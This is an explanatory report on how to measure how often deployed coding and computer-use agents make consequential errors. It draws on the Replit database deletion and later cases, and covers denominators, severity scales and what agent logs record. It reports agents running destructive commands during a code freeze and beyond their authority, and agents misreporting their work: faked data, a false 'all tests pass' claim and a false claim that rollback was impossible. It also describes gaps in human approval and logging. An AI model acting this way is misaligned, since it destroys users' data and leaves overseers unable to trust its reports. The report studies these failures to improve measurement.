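# How Often Deployed Coding and Computer-Use Agents Make Consequential Errors

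## Why publicized failures do not give an error rate

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task. It receives an instruction, requests an action, takes in the result and requests another action, until it sends a final message or a person stops it. Coding agents read, write and run software on a developer's machine or on servers. Computer-use agents operate a browser or desktop by clicking and typing. A tool call is any action an agent requests, such as a file edit, a form submission or an operating system command. A session is one continuous stretch of work between a user and an agent, and it may include two tool calls or several hundred. A trace is the ordered record of the instructions, tool calls, results and messages in an agent's run.

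Most mistakes that agents make do little harm, like a typo that the next test run catches. A consequential error is a mistake that destroys or exposes something of value, exceeds the agent's authority, or misleads the user about the state of the work. The base rate of such errors is how often they happen across all the cases in which they could have, including those in which nothing went wrong. The public knows about agents' errors mostly from a few widely reported failures. One of the best documented took place in July 2025.

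### The Replit case

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community and events business for people who build online software companies. In July 2025 he was making an app for that community on Replit, a service on which users describe the software they want and an agent writes, tests and publishes it. People call this way of working "vibe coding". Lemkin posted about it almost daily, at first with delight. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) traces his posts through the week. On July 17 he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood, and reported $607.70 in charges beyond his monthly plan. A day later he complained that the agent had been hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports, and "lying about our unit test". (A unit test is a small automatic check that one piece of a program works.)

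Lemkin then found that the agent had deleted his live database. By SaaStr's own account, the loss included 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, an instruction he called a code and action freeze. According to Fortune (2025), when he questioned the agent, it described running unauthorized commands and "panicking" over database queries that had come back empty. It also told him that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not help because every version of the database was gone. But the rollback worked, and Lemkin got his data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described rollback as covering database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

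In a public post on July 20, which LatestLY reproduced, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible." A production database is the one that a live app and its customers depend on, and a development database is a separate copy for trying things out. Replit had been using a single database for both. Over that weekend, the company began to separate them automatically. It also announced an easier restore function, access for the agent to Replit's documentation, and a planning mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without altering the code. NDTV reported that Masad also promised a postmortem and a refund for Lemkin.

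Replit kept the development and production databases separate. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes a system in which changes go to the development database and developers must move them into production by hand. According to Replit's current documentation, each database has its own recovery path, and customers can restore production data from the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan. Enforcing a freeze was harder. On July 20 Lemkin wrote that users of such tools had no way to do it, and by his account the agent broke the freeze again seconds later. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would truly enforce a freeze either.

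The case contains three kinds of consequential error. The agent destroyed data when it deleted the records. It acted without authority when it ran commands during the freeze, and this would have been true even if the commands had done no damage. Its false statements about the unit test and the rollback were misreports, meaning statements by an agent about its own work that its trace contradicts or does not support. These errors occurred together here, but they often occur separately. An agent with full permission can wipe the wrong table, and an agent can invent a test result for correct code, which misleads the user but breaks nothing. A count of deletions therefore gives little idea of how common misreports are.

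### Transcript and trace

Nearly all the public evidence about how the agent behaved in these incidents consists of chat screenshots, which show only the messages between user and agent. A trace also records the tool calls and their results, which are needed to determine whether the agent misreported what it did or found.

Consider an invented example. The owner of an online shop asks a coding agent to correct the way the shop calculates delivery dates, and to run the tests afterwards. A few minutes later the agent writes that it has fixed the bug and that "all tests pass". The transcript consists of a request and a cheerful answer. Between the two, the trace records the following:

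| Tool call | Result |
|---|---|
| Open the delivery-date file | Contents of the file |
| Change one line of the file | Change saved |
| Run the test program in the shop folder | "0 tests found"; program ends |

The tests were in a different folder, so none ran and none failed. No test result supports the agent's final message, but the shop owner cannot learn this from the chat. The owner might find out by running the tests, or from a customer whose parcel has a delivery date in the past, or might never find out. The message is a misreport even if the one-line change is right.

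A transcript can also make things look worse than they were. The Replit agent wrote, "I destroyed months of work in seconds," but the work turned out to be recoverable. When a user asks an agent to explain itself, the model generates a new answer that fits the conversation so far. That answer may draw on the record of its earlier actions, but it can be wrong like any other text the model produces. The agent's statement that it "panicked" therefore doesn't establish the cause. The trace of its actions would show which command emptied the tables, how long after the freeze instruction it ran, and whether the agent had looked for a backup before denying that one existed.

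Without the trace, accounts of even this heavily covered case disagree on simple points. SaaStr connects Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters to the code freeze, while The Register quotes him on eleven such warnings in a passage about 4,000 fictional people the agent had put into a database. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", but Lemkin wrote in his own post that the rollback recovered it. The deletion is well established, since Masad confirmed it against Replit's interest. It is nearly as certain that the agent made a false claim about recovery, because recovery succeeded. Outsiders have mainly Lemkin's word for what the agent said about the unit test.

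Traces also have gaps, which depend on what the agent's software logs. But they make it possible to check an agent's statements against its actions, even in sessions nobody complained about.

### From one case to a rate

Lemkin's project had run for nine days and, by SaaStr's count, more than 100 hours when the agent deleted its database. That is about one deletion per hundred hours for this project, but the figure can't be used to estimate the rate for agents in general. The project's hours were publicized only because they ended in a deletion, and users whose databases survived had no incident to post about.

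A little arithmetic shows how much is missing. Let N be the number of entries about agent errors in some public collection over a year, S the number of sessions in that year, r the number of errors per session, and q the average number of entries that each error leads to. Then

N = S × r × q

A collection of publicized failures shows how many were publicized, not how often agents fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that a collection has 12 entries about deleted databases. If users ran 100 million sessions and one in a hundred deletions produced an entry, there were 1,200 deletions, or 12 per million sessions. If users ran a billion sessions and half of the deletions produced an entry, there were 24 deletions, or 0.024 per million sessions. Both rates are consistent with the same 12 entries, although they differ by a factor of 500.

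Calculating an accident rate requires a measure of exposure as well as a count of accidents. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, cites air travel as its model, where fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. No one could have calculated that decline from newspaper reports of crashes alone. The equivalent measure of exposure for agents is missing, and it is harder to define than passenger miles because the possible errors vary between sessions. For example, an agent can delete a live database only in a session where it has access to one.

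The factor q is at least as troublesome as S, because it varies from error to error. Lemkin had an audience, a running diary and a dramatic loss, and Replit's chief executive replied to him by name. On Replit's user forum, a customer in the thread *Lost of database records-horror story in progress* describes losing every record in a project's only database, getting an error from the revert function, and waiting for support while the seven-day recovery window ran out. Another user replies with a similar loss. It is unclear whether an agent caused either loss, as is typical of failures that no journalist investigates.

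For misreports, q is probably close to zero. A user will complain about a false "all tests pass" only after checking it, and users who check are likely to be the careful ones, on projects where they already suspect something. Overreach that breaks nothing is similarly easy to miss. Deleted databases are much easier to notice, so the publicized cases overrepresent destroyed data and don't show that agents delete databases more often than they misdescribe their work.

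### How a failure enters a database

Incident collections are meant to improve on newspaper coverage by gathering cases under consistent rules. Of the two main collections, the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, has the more careful procedure. Anyone may submit a case, and the instructions are to submit when in doubt. According to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an editor checks that the source describes a specific event and identifies an AI system, that the harm probably would not have happened in the same way without that system, that the harm was real or narrowly avoided, and that the evidence is adequate. The editor then searches for an existing record of the event, adds the article to it as another "report" if there is one, and assigns a new incident number only if there is not.

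This procedure handles duplicates well. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the record of the Replit case, groups five news reports under one number. That is close to the database's average, since *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives a total of over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident. Counting articles would therefore overstate the number of events about fourfold, with the largest overcount for the most famous ones. The Replit record also links to a similar case from the same month, with only one report, in which Google's coding agent Gemini CLI reportedly deleted a user's files.

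Other rules make sense for an archive but make the entries unsuitable for measuring how agents behave. Atherton and McGregor exclude ordinary friction, model errors that stay inside testing or private drafting, and most events that a built-in safeguard contained. If a Replit agent today issued the same destructive command as in July 2025, but the command hit only the development database, the case would most likely not qualify, even though the agent had made the same error. Better safeguards can therefore lower the number of entries without any change in the agent's behavior. The incident database may also file a repeat of a known failure, with the same system, similar causes and similar harm, as a "variant" under the first incident, although estimating an error rate requires counting repeats.

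Atherton and McGregor say the collection is not "a comprehensive denominator for risk rates". They expect it to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to miss harms inside private organizations, where much professional software work takes place.

A rise in the database's yearly totals does not show that the error rate rose. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year before 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. These totals cover AI of every sort, including deepfakes and self-driving cars, but a count limited to agents would be just as hard to interpret. The total rose by 55 percent from 2024 to 2025. If use doubled over that year and the chance of an error becoming an entry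 stayed constant, errors per unit of use fell by 22 percent. If use stayed flat and journalists became 55 percent more likely to write such stories, the error rate did not change. Editors also keep adding incidents to past years, so the totals change after they are first published, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes.

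The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the other main collection, a monitor that relies on software, whereas the AI Incident Database relies on editors. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) and unrelated news. Other models write the summaries and merge similar events. The monitor misses any event that the news did not cover. It can also count one failure several times if coverage continues, because the OECD says articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to be misclassified as a separate event.

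Stanford HAI reports that the OECD's monitor peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The difference comes largely from how each collection searches and what it includes. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, from older machine-learning techniques to language models, and has been relabeling earlier entries to match. Such a change can alter the trend even if the number of actual incidents stays the same. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, the OECD's own analysis of the data, examines each theme's share of media coverage, which is a fair description of what the monitor measures.

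Automatic summaries also introduce errors about severity. The monitor's entry on Lemkin's database, OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss", but the data was recovered. Anyone who used such entries to rank incidents by harm would place this one a level too high and could not detect the mistake from the entry alone.

### What a publicized case can establish

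A single confirmed case proves that a failure is possible. Before July 2025, a Replit customer might reasonably have assumed that an agent working on a draft could not affect live customer data, and SaaStr had assumed roughly that. One deletion showed that the assumption was wrong. Confirmed cases also give a minimum for the total number of errors.

The sequence of events is more useful. According to SaaStr, the agent got empty results from its queries and ran destructive commands, which reached real records because the preview and live versions of the app shared one database. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, so nothing blocked commands that violated it. The agent also had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may explain why it gave a false answer about recovery. Most of this is Lemkin's reconstruction, but it closely fits the repairs Replit made, which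 were to separate the databases and give the agent the documentation.

Later cases suggest that parts of this sequence recur with other products. In March 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online community DataTalks.Club, was moving a website to new servers with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) reports that the agent ran destructive commands in Terraform, a tool that builds and removes servers from written instructions, and deleted both the live system and its backups. A similar report about a company called PocketOS followed in April. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists lost reservations and customer records among the consequences. Because the monitor made a mistake about Replit, first-hand accounts would be needed to confirm that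 either loss was permanent. In both cases, the agent could reach the backups as well as the live data. An engineer can look for and remove that weakness without knowing how often it leads to disaster.

The July 2025 case is weak evidence about what Replit's customers face now, because Replit changed the relevant part of its design within days. Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its name. The case is still good evidence about an agent with write access to a shared database.

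Investigators can use publicized failures to decide what to search for when they measure error rates. Traces can show a destructive command sent to a production database, a tool call made after an instruction to change nothing, or a message saying that tests passed with no test result before it. Investigators can look for these patterns in ordinary sessions, most of which were never publicized.

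## Choosing what to divide by and how to rank the harm

The same agent errors can look fairly common or extremely rare depending on the denominator, the measure of use that researchers divide them by. A plain rate also counts a lost customer database the same as a lost scratch file, so researchers rank errors by severity, but their scales measure quite different things.

The numerator also needs a counting rule, because an investigator could count one bad command that empties ten tables as one error or ten. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a collection of records, each of which can cover a single event, a whole campaign or a distinct vulnerability, depending on written rules for merging and splitting. That works for an archive, but a rate needs a unit of roughly constant size. The examples below count one event per mistaken decision, however many files or tables it affects.

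### Seven rates from the same ten events

Suppose a company reviews a month of its coding agent's work and finds 10 harmful events in 20,000 sessions of 60 tool calls each. These figures are invented, but 60 calls per session is realistic. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a public collection of 6,000 sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session. Suppose also that 0.8 percent of the company's calls are irreversible, meaning no ordinary step can undo them, and that all 10 harmful events came from these calls.

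| Denominator | Amount in the month | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,200,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Turns | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Sessions | 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Tasks | 16,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Irreversible actions | 9,600 | 1 in 960 |
| Users | 4,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Hours of unattended work | 2,000 | 1 in 200 |

All seven rates are correct. A vendor could advertise the first and a critic could quote the last.

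Tool calls are the easiest to count, since each one can leave its own entry in a log. A company that supplies a model to other firms may have no better unit. Anthropic reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it has no reliable way to group requests from its customers' software into sessions. But the amount of work in a tool call varies. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) let agents put several database statements into one call. An agent that needlessly reads every file twice also lowers its error rate per call without making fewer errors.

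Long tasks also dominate a rate calculated across all calls. Suppose one task takes 1,000 commands and another takes 10, and each includes one dangerous command. The pooled rate is 2 in 1,010, or 0.2 percent. The tasks' separate rates are 0.1 percent and 10 percent, which average about 5 percent. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through typed commands, averages by task when it measures risky commands, such as those with irreversible effects or excessive privileges. This average is a better guide to what happens in a typical task, but the pooled rate is more useful for judging the total amount of risky activity.

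A turn is a user's message plus everything the agent does before it stops. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but in early January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A per-turn error rate gives both the same weight. An agent can also lower its rate by stopping to ask needless questions, because each answer starts another turn. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 breakdowns per turn in code editors and 0.051 at the command line, but that doesn't show which is safer, because developers use the two for different work.

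A per-session rate is closer to what a user wants to know, which is how likely something is to go wrong after they start the agent. But sessions vary in length, and one with two tool calls counts as much as one with several hundred. A company could lower its rate by nudging users to open a new session for every request. The rate also depends on whether it counts events or sessions with at least one event. If all ten events in the example had happened in one session, the share of sessions affected would be 1 in 20,000.

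A rate per task would be the most useful for comparing an agent with a person who does the same job, but it is hard to decide where a task begins and ends. Experimenters can define tasks in advance, as Kaya and colleagues did. In real use, one session may include three small jobs and a large job may take a week of sessions, so someone has to draw the boundaries afterward. A per-task rate also looks better when users give the agent easier work.

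Rates per user show how widely the harm spreads, but they depend heavily on how much each person uses the agent. At one harmful event per 2,000 sessions, a developer who runs ten sessions on each of 250 working days has about a 71 percent chance of at least one such event in a year, while someone who runs one session a week has a chance of under 3 percent. A product can therefore lower its per-user rate by attracting many people who barely use it. These percentages assume that errors are independent. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns tend to recur in adjacent sessions on the same project, which would concentrate them on fewer people.

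Samples of sessions are a poor basis for per-user rates. One Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each, but it reports average use of 20 hours a week. The sample presumably misses most of what those people did with the tool.

### Hours, and what counts as unattended

An hourly error rate for agents that work alone depends on whether the hours are clock time or working time, which can differ a great deal. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarizes the company's study of its own staff, in which interactive sessions were idle about 80 percent of the time, waiting for a person to answer. A session open for ten hours may therefore include two hours of work. If the Replit agent was idle for the same share of Lemkin's 100-hour project, it deleted his database after about 20 hours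 of work.

Parallel agents create the opposite problem, because four agents can do four hours of work in one hour of clock time. An hourly rate also makes faster models look worse. If a new model does the same tasks twice as fast with the same number of errors, its hourly error rate is twice the old model's.

"Unattended" is also hard to define, because users can approve an agent's actions without checking them carefully. Claude Code's default settings long required users to approve commands and file changes, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93 percent of these prompts and over time stop paying close attention. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Unless, relays later Anthropic figures, published with a trial of 1,053 paid testers, showing that human review caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands while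 an automated check caught 89 percent. An hour of clicking "approve" may be closer to unattended work than to careful review, and approval logs don't show how carefully the user checked each action.

### Dividing by opportunities

The remaining approach is to divide only by the occasions on which a particular harm could have happened, which can give a very different rate. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a database where agents with restricted permissions were working. The agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, or 0.6 percent. But they found the password in only 106 trials, so they used it in 23 percent of the trials where they could have. The first figure depends on how often agents find the password, so the second is a much better guide to what these agents do once they have found it. The agents were small open-weight models, so neither figure carries over to the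 leading commercial agents.

The numerator must match the denominator. If only four of the ten events in the invented month came from irreversible actions, the rate for those actions is 4 in 9,600, or 1 in 2,400, and the other six events need their own denominator. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in systems with several agents, adds that an outcome nobody assessed does not count as a zero, and that a group with no eligible cases has no rate. For example, a company whose agent never had access to a live database can't claim a deletion rate of zero.

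Opportunities for consequential errors are harder to identify than tool calls. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent acting can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Whether the same delete command meets these conditions can depend on the server where it runs.

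Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility. Sufi then reviewed a sample and gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the draft labels, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. He mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so these figures don't measure independent agreement. They still suggest that any count of irreversible actions depends a lot on who counts them. If the true share of irreversible actions in the invented month were 0.4 percent, the rate would be 1 in 480, and if the share were 1.6 percent, the rate would be 1 in 1,920.

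This denominator also creates a bad incentive. An agent can lower its error rate by sending hundreds of unnecessary but harmless emails, because each one counts as an irreversible action, while an agent that avoids irreversible steps gets no credit for it. It is best to publish both the rate per opportunity and the rate per session, so that readers can see changes in how often agents take risky actions. Since agents have no common unit like vehicle miles for cars, anyone who publishes a rate should also publish the raw counts so that others can use a different denominator.

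### What Anthropic's tool-call study measured

The 0.8 percent in the example comes from the February 2026 study in which Anthropic examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses its Claude models. Claude labeled each call after reading it in context, including the operator's instructions and the conversation so far. About 0.8 percent of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 percent came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73 percent seemed to have a human in the loop in some way.

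These figures measure exposure, meaning how often agents take actions that would be hard to undo if they were wrong. They don't count errors. Most irreversible actions are presumably correct, such as sending an email that the customer was expecting. An agent can also make a serious error without taking an irreversible action, for example by telling its user that untested code works.

With almost a million calls, the sampling error on the 0.8 percent is only about plus or minus 0.02 percentage points. Labeling mistakes matter far more. If Claude wrongly marked 1 in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, those mistakes would account for 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its researchers from inspecting customer traffic. When they checked the human-involvement labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right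 when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. They therefore treat their estimates of human involvement as an upper bound.

The traffic also included tests, and Anthropic could not separate real actions from simulated ones. It believes many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were security evaluations, and it could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered ever took place. Anthropic may also miss some human review, since a customer's staff might check an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

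Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, a deployment that makes thousands of small file edits counts for much more than one that finishes its job in three steps. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. If coding agents mostly edit files and customer-service agents mostly send messages, the share of irreversible actions could differ several-fold between them, and the 0.8 percent average would be wrong for both. Averages also hide differences by task difficulty, since some form of human involvement appeared in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. The data cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026.

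*How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines exposure through the supply of tools. It sorts 177,000 published agent tools into those that perceive (such as a search), those that reason (such as a calculator) and those that act on something outside the agent. Claude also did this sorting, and human checkers agreed with it 81 percent of the time. A list of published tools shows what agents could do but gives little evidence of what they actually do, and only 2,467 of the 11,174 tool packages that include action tools have any download data.

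### Three severity scales

The first scale ranks damage. Tang and colleagues studied logs of coding sessions for breakdowns that a developer had visibly objected to, and had a model assign each one a level:

- **None:** nothing was harmed, and the developer did not act on misleading output.
- **Effort or trust cost only:** the developer spent real attention on misleading output, but the system was unharmed.
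- **Easily reversed damage:** the agent changed the code or system, and the developer could undo it within the conversation or with a quick revert.
- **Damage that is hard to reverse:** the change requires substantial reconstruction or is effectively permanent.

A separate label covers cases where the log doesn't show the outcome. When several levels apply, only the highest one counts. For actual damage, the scale also records where it occurred, from the code the agent was working on, to the rest of the project, the machine's configuration, and external systems such as a live website.

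Transluce, an AI research lab, labels each session as severe or not. Its judges look for sessions in which the agent overstated its success or weakened a check on its own work. Such a session is severe if the consequences were serious or the conduct was flagrant. Serious consequences include unreviewed code that reaches production and a misreported operation that is hard to revert. Flagrant conduct includes inventing test results and breaking a rule that the agent had acknowledged. Honest mistakes don't qualify as severe, and the behavior still counts if the agent's work is later repaired.

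The third scale is the risk score in Anthropic's tool-call study, which runs from 1 to 10. A 1 means no consequences if something goes wrong, and a 10 means the action could cause substantial harm. Anthropic wrote no criteria for the levels in between and relied on Claude's general judgment. It says the scores are more useful for comparing actions than on their own. The average scores for groups of similar actions included 3.6 for deploying fixes to live web applications, 4.4 for retrieving patients' medical records, and 6.0 for hiding code that steals access keys. The score depends on what could happen, so an action can get a high score even if it goes perfectly.

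Another invented case from the online shop helps compare the three. The owner asks the agent to remove some test orders from the live database, and to ask before it deletes anything. The agent agrees, then deletes the entire orders table without asking. The owner protests, finds a backup from a minute earlier and restores everything in five minutes. The table below rates this event and three variations on it. The scores in the last column are guesses because that scale has no criteria.

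| What happened | Tang and colleagues | Transluce | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent broke its promise to ask; the owner restored a backup | Easily reversed damage | Severe | About 6 |
| Same conduct, but no backup existed | Damage that is hard to reverse | Severe | About 6 |
| Same conduct, but the database refused the command | None, or effort only | Severe | About 6 |
| The owner had approved a deletion, the agent confused two similar table names, and no backup existed | Damage that is hard to reverse | Not severe | About 6 |

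The damage scale gives the honest mix-up the same rating as the broken promise without a backup. The Transluce label rates those two differently, but gives the blocked command the same rating as a permanent loss. Anthropic's score is nearly the same in all four cases, because the agent requested much the same action on a live database each time. Two studies of identical sessions could therefore report different rates of severe errors just because the researchers chose different scales.

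### Harm, near misses and conduct

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, describes risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. This single number is sensible for an insurer but leaves out too much for someone trying to improve an agent. Violations with a severity of 1 that occur in one session in ten produce the same risk as violations with a severity of 100 that occur in one session in a thousand, but the remedies for the two have little in common.

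Three separate scores would be more informative: the harm that occurred, the harm that would have occurred if a safeguard or luck had not prevented it, and how badly the agent behaved given its instructions and what it knew. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation group METR, already splits behavior further by scoring overreach and deception separately. It covers 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and only 25 of them involve both.

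Backups show most clearly why harm and conduct need separate scores. In one part of their experiment, Kaya and colleagues used a script instead of an AI to run a fixed set of 22 database mistakes on four database systems, with and without the minimum backup setup that each vendor recommends. With that setup, they could undo every loss of the records they were tracking. Since the mistakes were the same in both conditions, the whole difference in lasting harm came from the backup setup.

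When AI agents did the work, the risk of permanent data loss also depended on the database. Under default settings, permanent loss of tracked records ranged from none in 432 trials on Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it empties or removes a table, to 15 percent of trials on MySQL and SQLite. The MySQL figure may be too high, because the experimenters had cleared a log that could have helped rebuild the data. In more than half of all trials with a loss, only a spare copy of one table was lost. Still, researchers who scored only lasting damage could easily mistake the effect of a database's default settings for an agent's good behavior.

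The publicized cases fit this pattern. Kaya and colleagues report that the DataTalks.Club data was recovered after a day from an internal snapshot held by Amazon's support staff, and that the hosting provider restored PocketOS's data from the provider's own backups. Like the Replit deletion, these losses were temporary because copies existed that the agents could not reach. Recovery lowers the harm score, though losing a database for a day is still harmful. It should not change the conduct score, because the agents did nothing to make those copies available.

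Backups also have limits. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a backup cannot undo disclosure. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the stranger keeps the list even if someone restores a backup. In their file experiments, restoring a whole saved copy also wiped out legitimate changes that someone had made after the agent's edit.

Near misses are the hardest of the three to score, because the scorer has to judge what would have happened. They are still worth scoring, because a command that a permission setting blocks today may get through on another customer's server tomorrow, and blocked commands are probably far more numerous than disasters. Attempts can also be hard to define. Kaya and colleagues' planned measure of attempted damage missed some kinds of update and included changes that the tasks had asked for. On that measure, attempts varied about 4.1 times as much between database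 systems as between models. When they added most of the missing updates, the ratio fell to between 2.5 and 2.9.

The main objection to three scores is that people can't reliably assign even one. Two researchers working with Tang and colleagues labeled the same 100 breakdowns and agreed on the damage level 71 percent of the time. The model that labeled the full dataset matched the researchers' final answers on damage 64 percent of the time, its lowest score on the six labels. Narrower questions might help, since a rater can decide whether a backup existed without judging how bad the deletion was. But Tang and colleagues had already separated what the agent did from the damage it caused, and the damage label was still unreliable. Published rates of severe errors should therefore include the agreement figures for the severity label and the number of cases at each level, so that readers can choose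 their own threshold for a severe error.

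## What agent logs record and what they leave out

Searching ordinary sessions for errors depends on what the agent's software recorded at the time. Coding agents can produce detailed logs, but the default settings often omit the most useful parts. Even a complete log covers only what the agent did and saw, so it can contain the command that emptied a table without showing whether anyone lost data.

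### Spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

Telemetry is data that software automatically sends about what it did. Much of it now follows OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many monitoring products support. The standard's basic unit is the span, a record of one operation. A span has a name, a start and end time, a status, a set of fields, and the identifier of the span that started it. These identifiers link the spans from an agent's turn into a tree, with the user's request at the root and the model calls and tool calls as branches. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the second agent's spans branch off from the tool call that launched it.

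OpenTelemetry publishes conventions for naming these spans in AI software and choosing their fields. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers steps such as invoking an agent or executing a tool. The fields include the model's provider, the tool's name and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Many fields are recommended, not required. Message content is opt-in, so software that follows the conventions doesn't record what the user asked or what the agent answered unless someone turns that on.

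The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that version 1.37 renamed the provider field, 1.38 added details of tool calls, and 1.41 required the name of each tool span to include the tool's name. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, still labels them "Development", and had made no official release there by August 21. OpenTelemetry also tells developers whose software follows version 1.36 or earlier not to change what it sends by default. Two products can therefore both follow the conventions and use different names for the same thing.

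Even simple counts are defined differently across tools. Claude Code's count of input tokens leaves out text that the model provider had cached from earlier requests, while OpenTelemetry's count includes it. The closest thing to a standard field for errors is an evaluation record, where software can give an answer a label such as "pass" or "fail". The label is free text, so "fail" may mean quite different things at different companies.

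### A deletion in Claude Code's export

According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, Claude Code can export running totals, log events, and traces. Traces are in beta and off by default. Each user prompt starts a new tree of spans, and all trees in a session share the same session number. Each tool call has one span for the wait for permission and another for execution.

In the earlier online shop example, the agent promised to ask before deleting any test orders and then emptied the whole orders table. The table below uses invented values to show roughly what Claude Code would export.

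| Event | Default fields | With all content settings on |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's request | Length of the prompt | Its text, including the instruction to ask first |
| The permission decision | Shell tool, accepted, source "config" | The command that empties the orders table |
| The execution | Success, 0.3 seconds, 12 bytes returned | The database's reply that it deleted 48,210 rows |
| The agent's final message | Length of the message | Its claim to have removed the test orders |

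In a log with only the default fields, a command that empties the wrong database table looks the same as one that lists the files in a folder. Both are logged as "success" if the tool runs without an error.

Content settings fix most of this. But when a tool call fails, the trace has no output for it. The log can include the full error message, but that may not reveal what the command did before it failed. The log events also cut any argument longer than 512 characters. If an agent writes a 300-line cleanup script and then runs it, the events keep the short command that started the script but only the script's opening lines. Two further settings let the traces hold more of the script, up to 60 kilobytes by default. Those settings also copy secrets and customer data into the logs, so many companies have good reason to leave them off.

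### Six facts an analyst would look for

To decide whether the deletion was a consequential error, and how bad it was, an analyst needs information that the agent's software mostly doesn't have.

| Fact | In Claude Code's export | Who holds the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's authority | Conversation text, changes of permission mode | The customer, who gave out the database password |
| A person's approval | Accept or reject, with a broad source | The tool maker's software and the user |
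| The database affected | The command, if content is on | The customer's settings and the database host |
| The data before and after | Only what the command printed | The database and its host |
| A backup | Nothing, unless the agent looked for one | The customer or the host |
| Later discovery of damage | Nothing, unless the user returns to the session | The customer, and perhaps the customer's own customers |

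When a log gives the source of an approval as "config", it can mean a rule in the project's settings, a company policy, a permission mode the user chose, a tool that is inherently safe, or an approval the user gave earlier in the session. The log doesn't record which of these applied, so an analyst who treats every "config" call as unsupervised will include some that a person had agreed to in advance. The waiting-time span helps a little, since half a second is too short for a user to read a long script, but a long wait could just mean that the user was away.

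The codes in agent logs also change between software versions. Until version 2.1.216, Claude Code labeled some technical failures of the permission prompt as user rejections, and it now labels them "config". In a chart that spans the update, users of the affected setups would seem to reject fewer calls even if their behavior hadn't changed.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, exports similar records. According to *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex logs whether each call was approved, denied or aborted, and whether that decision came from the settings or the user. It records the approval policy and sandbox mode at the start of every session, which gives an analyst some idea of what the agent could do without asking. Codex also leaves out the text of prompts by default.

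It is harder to tell from logs whether an agent was authorized to act. Since August 11, 2026, Anthropic has offered companies a compliance service that returns full transcripts of Claude Code sessions on their developers' machines. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026), a vendor's blog post, points out that Anthropic acknowledges the logs cannot confirm that anyone had properly granted the agent its access. In the shop's case, the command would look the same whether the owner had issued a password for this job or the agent had found an old one in a settings file.

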